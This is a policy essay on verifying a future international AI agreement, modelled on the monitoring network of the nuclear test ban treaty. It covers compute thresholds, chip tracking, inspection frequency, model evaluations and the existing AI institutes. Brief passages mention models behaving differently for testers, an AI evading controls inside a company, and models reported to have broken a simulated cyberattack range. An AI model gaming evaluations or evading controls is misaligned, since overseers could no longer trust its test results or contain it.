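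The last trial began on January 1, 1995, while diplomats were negotiating the treaty. A single centre in Arlington, Virginia, had to process about ten times as much data as any existing seismic monitoring system. Ringdal (1996), in *Monitoring a CTBT*, reports that one centre could do the work. In regions with enough stations, the network detected and located events about as well as theory predicted. But recruiting countries was harder and slower than the group had expected, and coverage was uneven. Much work remained before the network could locate events everywhere on land to within 1,000 square kilometres, which the treaty later made the largest area inspectors may search. Ringdal also found it helpful to have the system evaluated by experts who knew it well but did not run it.

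Ringdal was the group's scientific secretary and Console was a member, so both had reason to think well of it. But the unflattering details of the first two trials come from the group's own reports.

By January 1996, most of the primary stations that negotiators had proposed for the treaty's network were already part of the trial. The group had worked only on seismology, but its data centre could also take in readings from the sound and radioactivity sensors that the treaty added. The scientists evidently didn't need to foresee the whole treaty to start early.

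Technical readiness did not get the text adopted, because the negotiators worked by consensus and a single state could block it indefinitely. Australia broke the deadlock by taking the draft to the UN General Assembly, according to the Lowy Institute's September 2026 article *AI needs trust*. The treaty opened for signature on September 24, 1996. The Arlington centre kept running until February 2000, and its software went to a new data centre in Vienna.

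### A network without a treaty in force

Thirty years later the treaty is still not in force. Tonga's ratification in 2026 brought the number of parties to 179, according to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026), but the treaty cannot take effect until 44 particular states have ratified it, and nine of them have not. The United States, China, Iran, Egypt and Israel have signed without ratifying. India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023.

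The signatories created a Preparatory Commission in November 1996 to build the monitoring network without waiting for the treaty to enter into force. By the end of 2025 it had certified 293 of the 321 planned stations and 14 of the 16 planned laboratories, or about 91% of the system, according to CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). CTBTO's *The Organization* lists more than 300 staff and a 2026 budget of $139.31 million. The facilities operate under provisional arrangements with their host countries. Of the 89 host countries, 50 have signed an agreement or arrangement with the commission, and 42 of these are in force.

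The network monitors for nuclear tests but does not yet verify compliance with the treaty. Its data are meant for that purpose once the treaty enters into force, according to CTBTO (2025), when member states would judge compliance. Until then, no state can demand an on-site inspection. The network nevertheless detected all of North Korea's declared nuclear tests, according to CTBTO (2026). Very small explosions are harder to detect, and governments still disagree over whether China carried out one in 2020.

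The provisional network also has money problems. The member states froze its budget in nominal terms for 2026 and 2027, although the commission says it can't go on using equipment past its useful life. The EU has expressed concern about how the freeze will affect the stations' upkeep.

### Monitoring AI without a treaty

In *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021), Whittlestone, a researcher at Cambridge, and Clark, who worked at the AI company Anthropic, made much the same complaint about AI as the two Swedes had made about seismology. They thought that calling experts together, which was how governments mostly learned about AI, was too slow and haphazard. They accepted that such meetings could work well in a field where little was known, but argued that without continuous monitoring a government often wouldn't realise it needed to hold one.

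They proposed that governments track AI research through publications and test results, examine products on the market for bias and other harms, and monitor who controls the chips, data and skilled people. Outside bodies could do part of the work, but governments would set the aims and keep the core data. They recommended starting with small pilot projects. They predicted that without monitoring, companies would keep surprising policymakers, who would then legislate in a hurry, and industry would pay for measurements that suited its own interests.

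Whittlestone and Clark made one of the earliest detailed cases for a permanent government capacity to monitor AI, but they did not design it to verify a treaty. They expected governments to see no more than an ordinary customer could, and said they were not asking for access to companies' secrets. A government could learn a good deal about products this way, but nothing about a secret training run that led to no product or publication.

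GovAI's later *Proposing a Foundation Model Information-Sharing Regime for the UK* went further, suggesting a voluntary pilot in which companies would tell the government about the compute and capability evaluations of some new models, including before release. In the United States, President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to notify the government of plans to train models with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, the same limit as in the hypothetical agreement. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, points out that the order never required companies to run any particular evaluation. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Executive orders are a poor basis for a record of normal activity, which needs to run for years without gaps, because the next president can cancel them.

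Britain already had its AI Security Institute when Australia announced an AI Safety Institute in December 2025, with A$29.9 million in funding over four years. The Australian institute has no explicit mandate to work on verification.

### Building the tools first

Two recent proposals would fund verification research before an agreement exists. Hastings-Woodhouse imagines that the US government has taken over development of the most advanced AI and runs it as a single project. She doesn't argue for or against this. One safeguard she recommends is a "Designated Verification Project", which would develop ways to check compliance with limits on AI, including controls built into chips, and would work with other countries on common standards. A separate division would track rivals' progress and prepare for diplomatic crises.

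The Lowy Institute article proposes a research programme in Australia that the new AI institute would plan with the office that handles the country's nuclear and chemical treaty obligations. Universities, start-ups and data centre operators could take part. The government would support voluntary pilots in which operators install monitoring equipment and admit researchers. The researchers could test, for instance, whether electricity use distinguishes training from other computing. Australia has no frontier AI company, so it has no laboratory to favour and less reason to steal a rival's methods. The article concedes that China is unlikely to regard an American ally as neutral.

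It also compares this plan to Australia's role in 1996, but that role was diplomatic, and the treaty Australia rescued is still not in force. Australia's part in the monitoring itself is a closer precedent. Australia ran one of the four data centres in 1991 and now hosts 21 of the network's facilities, the third most of any country.

Voluntary pilots would address a difficulty in copying the seismic trials. The scientists in those trials could practise on earthquakes, which happened every day and which they needed no permission to study. Researchers who want to practise on data centres need permission from a fair number of the companies that run them. Suppose a team tries a detection method on 20 data centres where it knows there is nothing to detect, and gets no false alarms. A method with a false alarm rate of 14% would pass this test about one time in twenty, since 0.86²⁰ is about 0.05.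 To rule out a rate of 5% with the same confidence, the team would need about 60 clean results, since 0.95⁶⁰ is also about 0.05. Australia has 160 data centres, so testing 60 is possible, although 60 similar buildings belonging to a few companies would be weaker evidence than 60 varied ones.

### Espionage, secrets and delay

Governments can research verification before an agreement exists without spying on anyone. Monitoring a country that hasn't consented can look like espionage, and some of it is, but countries in the 1984 trial offered readings from their own stations. The Center for Seismic Studies, an American centre that worked on the trial, described the system as based on voluntary submission and exchange of data. A government can likewise test power meters in its own data centres.

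The suspicion becomes more reasonable if the staff who design inspection methods also gather intelligence on rivals, because a rival could then suspect that they designed a method to collect its secrets. This is a good argument for keeping the two tasks apart, as Hastings-Woodhouse's plan does, and for publishing the methods.

Companies have more to lose than seismologists did. Seismic data were useful to everyone, and two civilian earthquake centres greatly improved their bulletins with results from the last trial. A company that hands over details of its training runs gets no comparable benefit, and a leak could help its competitors. As a partial answer, a data centre could adopt the group's two levels of data, reporting summary figures routinely and releasing details only when the figures looked odd. But the seismologists seem to have chosen two levels mainly because waveforms were too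 bulky to send, and by 1991 they were exchanging tens of thousands of them, so a company might fairly expect monitors to keep asking for more data.

Open research also shows potential cheats what the monitors can't detect. In 1969 leading seismologists from ten countries acknowledged in a published study that explosions below one kiloton were hard to detect, especially if the tester muffled them. Anyone planning a secret test could read the study, but so could the negotiators, who might otherwise have agreed to a limit that nobody could enforce.

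The danger that research will become a substitute for agreement is harder to dismiss. The nuclear powers went on testing bombs while their scientists exchanged earthquake readings, and a government that doesn't want a ban can always ask for one more trial of the monitoring system. The finished network also didn't persuade the remaining states to ratify the test ban treaty. Robert Floyd, the head of the test ban organisation, says in AP's *Head of organization overseeing nuclear test ban treaty issues warning* (2026) that there were more than 2,000 tests before the treaty opened for signature and fewer than a dozen afterwards. The network may have contributed to this drop, but the Cold War had also ended, and most of the nuclear powers had political reasons to stop.

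Still, the scientists' slow work does not seem to have delayed the treaty. Serious negotiations began only in 1994 and took less than three years. That was too short for the diplomats to design a global network, test it and discover that four data centres would produce four different lists. They could agree on monitoring so quickly because the group had spent 18 years preparing for talks that might never have happened. An opening for an AI agreement could be just as short, and a government that began its research only then would probably have to settle for rules it already knew how to check.

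A government could make stalling harder by giving its researchers deadlines and specific questions from the negotiators. For example, it might ask whether they can tell a large training run from other computing with fewer than 5% false alarms, and require them to publish an answer within two years, even if the answer is no.

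## What to watch and how often

The seismologists who prepared the test ban had one main kind of signal to record, but an AI monitoring office has four things to watch: chips and the data centres that house them, training runs, the capabilities of finished models, and incidents in which an AI system causes serious harm or nearly does. Information about them goes out of date at very different rates. A large data centre takes months to build and stays where it is, while a training run can be over in days.

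*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) divides the checking of large-scale computing into four parts. Officials need to confirm that a country describes its declared computing truthfully, that this computing obeys the rules, that the known data centres are doing no other large jobs, and that there are no hidden data centres. A country that wants to cheat will exploit whichever check is weakest. If officials would catch 95% of violations at known sites but only 30% at hidden ones, their real detection rate is closer to 30%, and spending more on the known sites will hardly improve it.

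### Chips and data centres

Large data centres are the easiest of the four to see from outside. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, measure sites in H100-equivalents, the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip, which performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second. Satellite images reliably reveal sites above about 10,000 H100-equivalents. A site that size draws around 10 megawatts and needs a large, distinctive cooling plant. At 1,000 H100-equivalents the cooling equipment looks like that of a hospital or a hotel, and at 100 the site fits in a 12-metre container. The 10,000 figure comes from a single analysis, whose software found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed every smaller one. Intelligence agencies may do better, but Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out that a state could hide a site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

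Whether this is good enough depends on the limit in the agreement. The next table shows how long a training run at each limit would take on such chips running at 40% of full speed, as in the earlier example.

| Limit on a training run | 1,000 chips | 10,000 chips | 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 29 days | 2.9 days | 7 hours |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 289 days | 29 days | 2.9 days |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 7.9 years | 289 days | 29 days |
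| 10²⁷ FLOP | 79 years | 7.9 years | 289 days |

To exceed a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP within a few months, a country would need a site that satellites can probably find. It could exceed a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP with only 1,000 chips running for a month in a building that looks like many others, so the stricter limit is much harder to police from outside. Koopmanschap and Barten found four proposed agreements that would ban training outright above a set amount of compute, ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP.

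Outsiders know more about who owns AI chips than about where they are. Epoch AI, a research group, counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide and traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them, but the sites in its catalogue of large data centres held only 15% of the total. Koopmanschap and Barten expect further work to trace many of the rest and leave about a million unaccounted for, of which a thousand chips would be 0.1%.

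Finding the rest requires cooperation. Electricity companies can see a steady 10-megawatt load, but smelters and cryptocurrency mines have similar ones. Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips from the factory than search for secret data centres, partly because so few companies make the chips. The Dutch company ASML makes all the machines that print the most advanced circuits, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures almost all advanced processors. Tracking works well for new chips, but for those already sold, inspectors would have to visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) rates such visits as established but invasive. Video inspections are intrusive mainly during setup. The same paper suggests that governments could test these methods now by using them to enforce chip export controls, and reuse them later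 for an international agreement.

A count of chips stays useful for a few months. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a draft treaty that would require each country to update its register of chips at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that wants to stop the development of AI far more capable than humans. The notice period matters because a lorry can move a thousand chips long before the next update is due.

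Even a perfect register of chips wouldn't show what they are being used for. The same data centre can be used to train a forbidden model or to answer customers' questions, so inspectors need to monitor the computing work itself.

### Training runs

A satellite can show that a data centre is operating, but not whether its chips are training a model. Scher and Thiergart think it would be difficult to tell what chips are doing from their power use alone if a government was trying to mislead inspectors. For known sites, they favour "compute accounting", as do Baker and colleagues. The operator lists every job its chips did over some period. Inspectors rerun parts of those jobs on computers that both sides trust, and sensors measure how much work the chips did in total. If the listed jobs account for nearly all of that work, too little is left over for a forbidden training run.

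These accounts need to be more exact at larger sites. On the assumptions above, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 29,000 chip-days. A site with 1,000 chips has 90,000 chip-days over 90 days, so inspectors could leave almost a third of them unexplained and still rule out the run. At a site with 100,000 chips, the same run would be about 0.3% of the 90-day total, so a small measurement error could hide it.

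Baker and colleagues describe three technical ways to collect the evidence. Security features inside the chips could log the chips' activity, which would give the most complete evidence, but countries may not trust whoever makes the chips. Devices on the cables between chips could copy the data passing through, and sensors could record power use. Some versions of these two methods would fit existing hardware. A newer proposal, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), would record traffic only where the data centre connects to the outside world. This would leave a single point to guard, but the proposal doesn't deal with undeclared chips.

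Inspectors could also make forbidden training runs impractical. Chips training a model together exchange far more data than chips answering users. Scher and Thiergart suggest fast connections within groups of, say, 128 chips and very slow ones between groups. The site could then serve customers but not train a large model efficiently. Inspectors would need access to the building but not to the operator's code.

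Baker and colleagues expect determined states to evade the technical methods until engineers develop them further. Governments could sooner use three methods that rely on people: whistleblower protection, staff interviews, and ordinary intelligence work. These apply to hidden sites as well as known ones. Nobody knows how well they would work, because that depends on how many people know about a secret project and how loyal they are.

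### How often inspectors have to look

Suppose inspectors visit a site every T days, always recognise a training run in progress, and find no trace of one that has finished. If a run lasts L days and starts at a random time, the chance that it falls wholly between two visits is 1 − L/T, or zero if L is greater than T.

| Days between visits | Chance of missing a 29-day run (1,000 chips) | Chance of missing a 2.9-day run (10,000 chips) |
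|---|---|---|
| 90 | 68% | 97% |
| 30 | 3% | 90% |
| 7 | 0% | 59% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% |

Monthly visits look adequate for the smaller site, but this depends heavily on the assumptions. If inspectors recognise a run only half the time, monthly visits miss it 52% of the time instead of 3%. The chips may also be faster. In some calculations, Scher and colleagues assume 50% utilisation and a less precise kind of arithmetic that roughly doubles an H100's speed. Under those assumptions, the 29-day run takes about 12 days, and monthly visits miss it about 60% of the time.

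A dishonest operator wouldn't start at a random time either. If it knew the visit dates, it could fit a 29-day run between two visits. If inspectors instead came unannounced at random times, on average every 30 days, they would have a 38% chance of missing the run whenever it started. That is worse than the 3% in the table, but the operator couldn't improve its chances by planning around the visits.

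Continuous records improve detection much more than extra visits do. If a sealed meter continuously records power use and network traffic, an inspector who arrives on day 90 can examine all 90 days, and the length of the run hardly matters. Visits are then mainly for checking that nobody has tampered with the meter. Nuclear inspectors already work this way. Scher and colleagues cite the International Atomic Energy Agency's figures of more than 1,400 surveillance cameras, 400 radiation and other sensors, and 23,000 seals on nuclear facilities. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes physical inspections as usable today but too labour-intensive to provide continuous monitoring, which is another reason to rely mostly on instruments.

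Inspectors can't leave the records unread for three months, though. Barnett (2026) points out in *The Closing Window* that a finished model is a file, so a country could hardly prove that it had deleted every copy. Training a frontier model may require 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a few chips in a single cluster can run it. Inspectors who find a forbidden training run on its third day can stop it, but if they find it two months after it ended, they can only report that the model exists.

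MIRI's draft treaty requires continuous checks on chip use at every declared site and gives inspectors constant physical access at first. If the available methods can't give enough assurance, the operator has to switch the chips off and let inspectors confirm that they stay off. This would be expensive for operators, who would also lose their income from ordinary customers, so they might accept better monitoring technology if it let them keep working.

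### Why compute limits go out of date

Governments would rather limit dangerous capabilities than arithmetic. The trouble, as Scher and colleagues explain, is that nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before its developer trains it, whereas anyone with the plans can estimate how much computing the training will take. They propose three limits:

- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, training is forbidden. This is slightly below the compute used for some models near the frontier in August 2025, such as DeepSeek-V3 at about 3 × 10²⁴, and below the level at which MIRI expects models to become dangerous with current methods.
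- Above 10²³ FLOP, further training of an existing model is forbidden. Between 50 and 100 models had already passed 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025, and the developers of many had released them for anyone to copy. A government can't recall those copies, but it can try to prevent large modifications.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, new training needs approval and inspectors monitor it. Below 10²² it needs no permission.

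The draft also requires any cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents to be in a monitored facility. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s could reach 10²² FLOP in 7.3 days but would need two years to reach 10²⁴. On the slower assumptions used for the tables above, those times are 18 days and five years. Either way, an unmonitored cluster of this size could easily pass the lower limit but would be impractical for passing the upper one. Satellites could not find so few chips, so this rule would depend on sales records and the domestic police.

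Scher and colleagues admit that nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous, and MIRI sets the limits low because of its view of the risk. The largest training runs have probably already exceeded 10²⁶ FLOP, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), and the draft would forbid runs a hundredth of that size. A less worried government could use the same monitoring methods with a higher limit, and the sites it had to watch would be easier to find.

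Any fixed number also loses its meaning over time, because better algorithms get the same performance from less compute. Estimates of how fast this happens vary widely:

- *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites a study of 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, in which the training compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months. That is a 2.7-fold fall each year, and the study's margin of error runs from about 1.8-fold to 6.3-fold.
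- The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of two- to sixfold a year.
- *From AGI to ASI* (2026) mentions a 2025 estimate of about sixfold for modern models.
- Barnett gives a range of three- to sixtyfold, taking in several studies.

If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, one that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today would take 10²² in a little over four years, and the draft would then let a developer reach it without permission. The same drop would take more than six years at twofold a year and about 13 months at sixtyfold. Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, or about two years' progress at the threefold rate.

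Small runs may not catch up at these rates. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) argues that most algorithmic progress so far has favoured large training runs, so a single yearly rate is misleading. If a treaty held training at 10²⁴ FLOP, some of the improvements measured at 10²⁶ might not help at all. But researchers limited to small runs would also try harder to improve them, so past rates could prove either too high or too low.

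Developers can also add capability after training. "Reasoning" models do better when they work for longer on each question, and a limit on training compute doesn't cover that extra computing. Barnett thinks this might force governments to monitor how people use models as well as how they train them. The problem would be smaller if dangerous performance took so much computing that only large, already monitored sites could provide it.

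MIRI's draft would ban research that makes general-purpose AI much cheaper to train, and governments would check compliance by interviewing researchers and tracking where they work. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier work, so the number of people to monitor is manageable. This monitoring would still be much more intrusive than counting chips, and it would become far less effective once AI systems could do the research.

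Baker and colleagues doubt that governments can enforce any fixed limit indefinitely. They see verification as a way to track the newest capabilities and prepare defences before those capabilities spread. An office that aims to buy time for those defences can concentrate on the few largest projects, where new capabilities are likely to appear first. An office enforcing a fixed limit would have to find every cluster large enough to exceed it, and the size needed to do so keeps falling.

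Under either plan, somebody has to measure how quickly the limit is going out of date. Inspectors can do this by testing the models that developers train each year in the band between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, and measuring how much more a run of the same size achieves than it did the year before.

### Model capabilities

Anyone can test a product on the market, so capabilities are partly visible from outside. Baker and colleagues list several gaps in such tests. The tests miss models that a company or an army uses privately, such as the secret frontier model in the example of the undeclared data centre. A dishonest developer might recognise the testers and give them different answers. The tests also reveal little about a model's history. If a model helps with something dangerous, a tester may be unable to tell whether its safeguards were always too weak or someone later removed them.

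For an unreleased model, testers need early access and proof that they have the right model. One approach uses "confidential computing", in which the hardware runs only a program that both sides have approved and releases only the result. This hides the model's weights (its internal values) from the tester and the test questions from the developer. The hardware can also confirm that the tested weights match those in use. Britain's AI Security Institute has piloted this with the AI company Anthropic and OpenMined, which develops privacy tools. Baker and colleagues expect that skilled attackers could break current versions, so the technique is better suited to a cooperative company than to a hostile state.

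Test results can go out of date quickly because each applies to a particular version of a model, with particular tools and a particular amount of time to work on each question. More training or better software around the model can change the result, so a calendar is a poor guide to when to test. Baker and colleagues suggest repeating tests at set amounts of training compute or when performance reaches set levels. It would also make sense to test with every release and every major change in how people can use the model.

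A test also shows only what the testers managed to get the model to do. If the model completes a dangerous task, that is good evidence that it can, but if it doesn't, it may be incapable or the testers may have asked in the wrong way. Two competent teams can get conflicting scores. Scher and Thiergart describe the science of evaluations as still in its early stages, so even a secure test of the right model may not tell a treaty's monitors what they need to know.

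### Incidents

Incidents differ from the other three because nobody knows when or where to look. An AI accident has no equivalent of the seismic waves from a nuclear test. The victim of a break-in by an AI agent may notice it, but if a model evades its controls inside a company, there may be no outside sign.

Monitoring incidents depends mostly on people reporting them. A company has to tell its own government, which then has to decide whether to warn others. Under MIRI's draft, each country would set up a secure way for researchers to report forbidden discoveries they make by accident, and any country that found an illegal training run on its territory would have to halt and report it.

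Baker and colleagues think that reporting duties would also help to establish who was responsible. A government should usually notice trouble at its own data centres before foreigners do. If it reports the trouble promptly, the company is probably at fault, but if it stays silent, that suggests the government was involved. This inference depends on how well the government monitors its own data centres, because a government with no inspectors may be silent simply because it doesn't know what happened.

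News of an incident is most useful in the first hours, when other operators may be able to protect themselves, but it is also least reliable then. An office should accept an incomplete first report and expect corrections. The final account remains useful for years as evidence of how systems fail.

Counts of reported incidents are easy to misread because reporting rates differ. If one country has 10 serious incidents in a year and its companies report 80% of them, while another has 30 and its companies report 20%, the records would show eight incidents in the first country and six in the second. The more dangerous country would look safer. Inspectors could estimate the reporting rate by comparing companies' reports with what they learn from victims, whistleblowers and interviews. Without such a check, a fall in reported incidents might only mean that companies had stopped reporting them.

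### Watching more closely over time

An office might have to increase its monitoring during an agreement even if nobody breaks the rules. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that have paused their most advanced AI work while their stocks of chips keep growing. The more chips a country has, the faster it could catch up or pull ahead in secret, and the less time the other would have to respond.

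In Gan's main example, one country starts six months behind the other and would need 12 months to catch up if it cheated from the first day. After two years of pause, it would need less than six. Monitoring has to become more thorough as this catch-up time shrinks, and eventually it costs more than the pause is worth to at least one side. This happens after almost 19 months of pause, when the catch-up time has fallen to 6.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring postpones this point to nearly 32 months, while doubling it makes the agreement unworkable from the start.

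These figures are illustrative and depend on assumptions about what each country gains from a pause, and on compute doubling every six months. The direction of the effect is more plausible than the dates. An office that read its meters only every 90 days could lose up to three months of a seven-month period before anyone knew there was a problem. Governments could also slow the growth in chips, and MIRI's draft would allow limits on annual global chip production.

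The frequencies in the table below are rough judgements based on how quickly each kind of information goes out of date. The exceptions are the 90-day register and the 14 days' notice, which come from MIRI's draft.

| Signal | Source | Useful frequency | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large data centres | Satellite images, building permits, company documents | Monthly | Misses smaller sites and doesn't show what the chips are doing |
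| Chip numbers and locations | Factory and sales records, national registers, inspections | Every 90 days, with 14 days' notice of transfers | Incomplete for chips sold before tracking began |
| Training runs at known sites | Operators' job records, power meters, network devices | Continuous recording, with checks at least daily at large sites | Immature technology, and small errors can hide a run at a very large site |
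| Secret projects | Whistleblowers, interviews, intelligence agencies | Continuous | Depends on someone talking or making a mistake |
| Progress in algorithms | Tests of models trained with similar amounts of compute | At least yearly, and after any major advance | Estimates vary widely, and progress can jump |
| Model capabilities | Tests of public products and, with access, unreleased models | At every release and major change | A failed attempt doesn't prove that the model lacks the capability |
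| Incidents | Companies, victims, whistleblowers, other governments | Immediately, with later corrections | Few reports may mean few incidents or poor reporting |

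## Who monitors AI now, and how they get access

No public institution yet monitors everything an AI agreement would depend on. The existing bodies mostly test models or summarise research, and intelligence agencies do any searching for undeclared data centres abroad. Some of these bodies can demand information by law, while others have to ask for it. The international panels mostly rely on published work.

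### Britain's AI Security Institute

Britain opened its institute in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. NDTV Profit describes it as the best-funded government agency that regularly evaluates powerful models. It had more than 100 technical staff by 2025. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced a further £120 million for its testing, research and work on technical standards.

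*Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, the founding document of Britain's AI Safety Institute, said that progress in AI should not catch Britain and the world off guard. Three years later, progress surprised the institute. Its staff had spent five months building and securing Zero Energy, a simulated company network for testing whether a model can carry out a cyberattack. Two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, broke through it, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra took just over five hours without human help. The Turkish news report *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli*, from TRT Haber, said that the institute had planned to use the test for several months and that the successful attack cost about $50 in computing.

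The simulated network had no human defenders, which made the attack easier than a real one. The models also lacked the safeguards that normally stop them from helping with attacks. An ordinary customer couldn't have run this test, because the public version would have refused at least some of the work. Special access therefore lets the institute both see a model early and find out what it can do without safeguards. That knowledge matters if someone steals the model or finds a way around its safeguards.

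The institute has no legal power to obtain any of this. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) explains that it relies on the companies' goodwill and that changing this would take legislation. In October 2025, a member of the House of Lords asked whether the institute would get binding regulatory functions. The minister replied that existing regulators should deal with most AI systems at the point of use (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). The institute can tell ministers that a model is dangerous, but it can't order a company to delay it.

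The AI Security Institute is part of the government it advises. It describes itself as a directorate of the science department, and it answers to ministers. Parliament has had more trouble getting a response from it. *Business and Trade Committee meeting* (Byrne, 2026), a letter from the chair of a House of Commons committee, complains that the institute took almost two months to answer a meeting request and then offered a date when members would be away.

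The institute takes part in diplomacy too. Britain will chair the G20 group of large economies in 2027, and Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants the group to agree on an AI safety compact. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* says the institute will publish details of new international standards for the members to discuss. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) says the institute's vice-chair is also security adviser to the government's AI taskforce.

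Technical staff who help to draft standards can warn diplomats about rules that nobody could check. But if the G20 adopts the institute's standards and the institute then reports on how well they work, it will be assessing its own proposals. The American inspectors who examined the verification bureau in 2004 raised a similar objection about Libya. Britain could reduce the problem by having some staff write the standards and others assess them.

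### The American bodies

The US counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology. It was called the US AI Safety Institute until the Trump administration renamed it in June 2025. Congress allowed it up to $10 million in 2024, a small sum for testing frontier models. Like the British institute, the centre tests models under voluntary agreements. Its advantage is that most leading developers are American and have many other reasons to stay on good terms with the US government.

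The centre's diplomatic role is more openly national than the British institute's. When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced its new name, he said it would guard against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. In September 2025 the centre reported that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek lagged behind American ones in performance and security. The finding may well be right, but Kydd's work on biased messengers suggests that Chinese officials would give it little weight, and that they would have more reason to believe the centre if it reported that a Chinese model was ahead.

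On October 4, 2026, President Trump announced a separate Super Intelligence Force, named with the term his administration now prefers for AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, heads it. Its other leaders run the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's research and engineering, and the government's personnel office. Eastern Eye's *Trump’s AI power move* reports that the force answers directly to Trump and his chief of staff and has 120 days to produce a report, which makes it due around early February 2027. The force's job is to coordinate the government's approach, and the administration has not presented it as a conventional regulator. STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026) reports that it will also review how companies report incidents and how the government can respond under existing law.

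The task force is made up of officials with other full-time jobs, so it is not a standing monitoring body, though it may recommend creating one. Its stated purpose is to keep the United States ahead. "The risk of not being first is high," Clayton said, according to Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026). As director of national intelligence, he oversees the agencies that watch foreign AI programmes, so he is well placed to bring their findings into AI policy. But he also has to defend a policy that is easier to justify if China is catching up than if it has slowed down. If the United States ever negotiated limits on AI, it would need some protection for analysts who found that China had slowed down.

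### Legal powers in Brussels and Beijing

The European Union has given its monitor much stronger legal powers. The AI Office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, and had more than 125 staff in 2025. Under the AI Act, the developer of a general-purpose model must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the test for "systemic risk". The law presumes that a model meets this test if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP of compute. The Commission can demand documents and test a model itself or through outside experts. From August 2026 it could also fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

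A scientific panel of up to 60 independent experts advises the AI Office. The panel can send a formal alert about a model it considers dangerous, and the Commission decides how to respond. This separates the technical warning from the legal decision, although the Commission both investigates and imposes fines. The Office cooperates with foreign institutes, while the Commission and the member states handle international negotiations.

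The EU AI Act applies only to models that developers place on the EU market. If an American company offers a model only to American organisations, the European Commission probably has no right to test it.

China's legal powers have a similar gap. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, requires public generative AI services that could influence opinion to undergo a security assessment and register. Rules that took effect in August 2023 also require companies to cooperate with inspections and explain their training data and algorithms. But the rules exempt organisations that develop models without offering them to the public in China. They also focus on content, so an inspector could approve a chatbot's answers without learning whether the underlying model could break into a computer network.

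China deals with foreign institutes through the China AI Safety and Development Association, which brings together universities, laboratories and state research bodies. It appeared publicly in Paris in February 2025. The association relies on its members' staff and can't make a Chinese company share information. Foreign scientists can discuss testing methods with it, but another government couldn't treat it as an inspectorate.

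An international network has connected the institutes of several governments outside China since November 2024. Its original members were Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. The network has no right to inspect anything. Its members have run joint tests to compare methods, including tests of the same models in different languages. Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that several members use Inspect, a free testing program from the British institute. Using the same software should make it easier to find the cause of disagreements like those between the seismic data centres in 1991.

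| Body | Staff or money | Power to demand information | Answers to | Part in diplomacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | More than 100 technical staff in 2025; a further £120 million announced in 2026 | None | Ministers | Drafts standards for the G20 and advises the prime minister |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Up to $10 million for its predecessor in 2024 | None; voluntary agreements | Commerce Department | Promotes American standards and opposes burdensome foreign rules |
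| US Super Intelligence Force | Led by senior officials with other posts | Existing powers of other agencies | President and his chief of staff | Coordinates policy at home |
| EU AI Office | More than 125 staff in 2025 | Yes, for models on the EU market | European Commission | Works with foreign institutes |
| Cyberspace Administration of China | National regulator | Yes, for public services in China | China's central leadership | Mainly a domestic regulator |
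| China AI Safety and Development Association | Staff of its member organisations | None | Its members and the Chinese authorities | Contact with foreign institutes |
| International network of institutes | Staff of its members | None | Member governments | Compares testing methods |

### The early access dispute of 2026

A foreign government was the obstacle to the British institute's access in 2026, but the institute had also lacked access earlier. In 2024 a committee of MPs reported that the institute had been unable to test some developers' models before release, although companies had agreed to such tests at the November 2023 summit. Rowe writes in *MPs on AI* that the committee wanted the government to name the companies that had refused.

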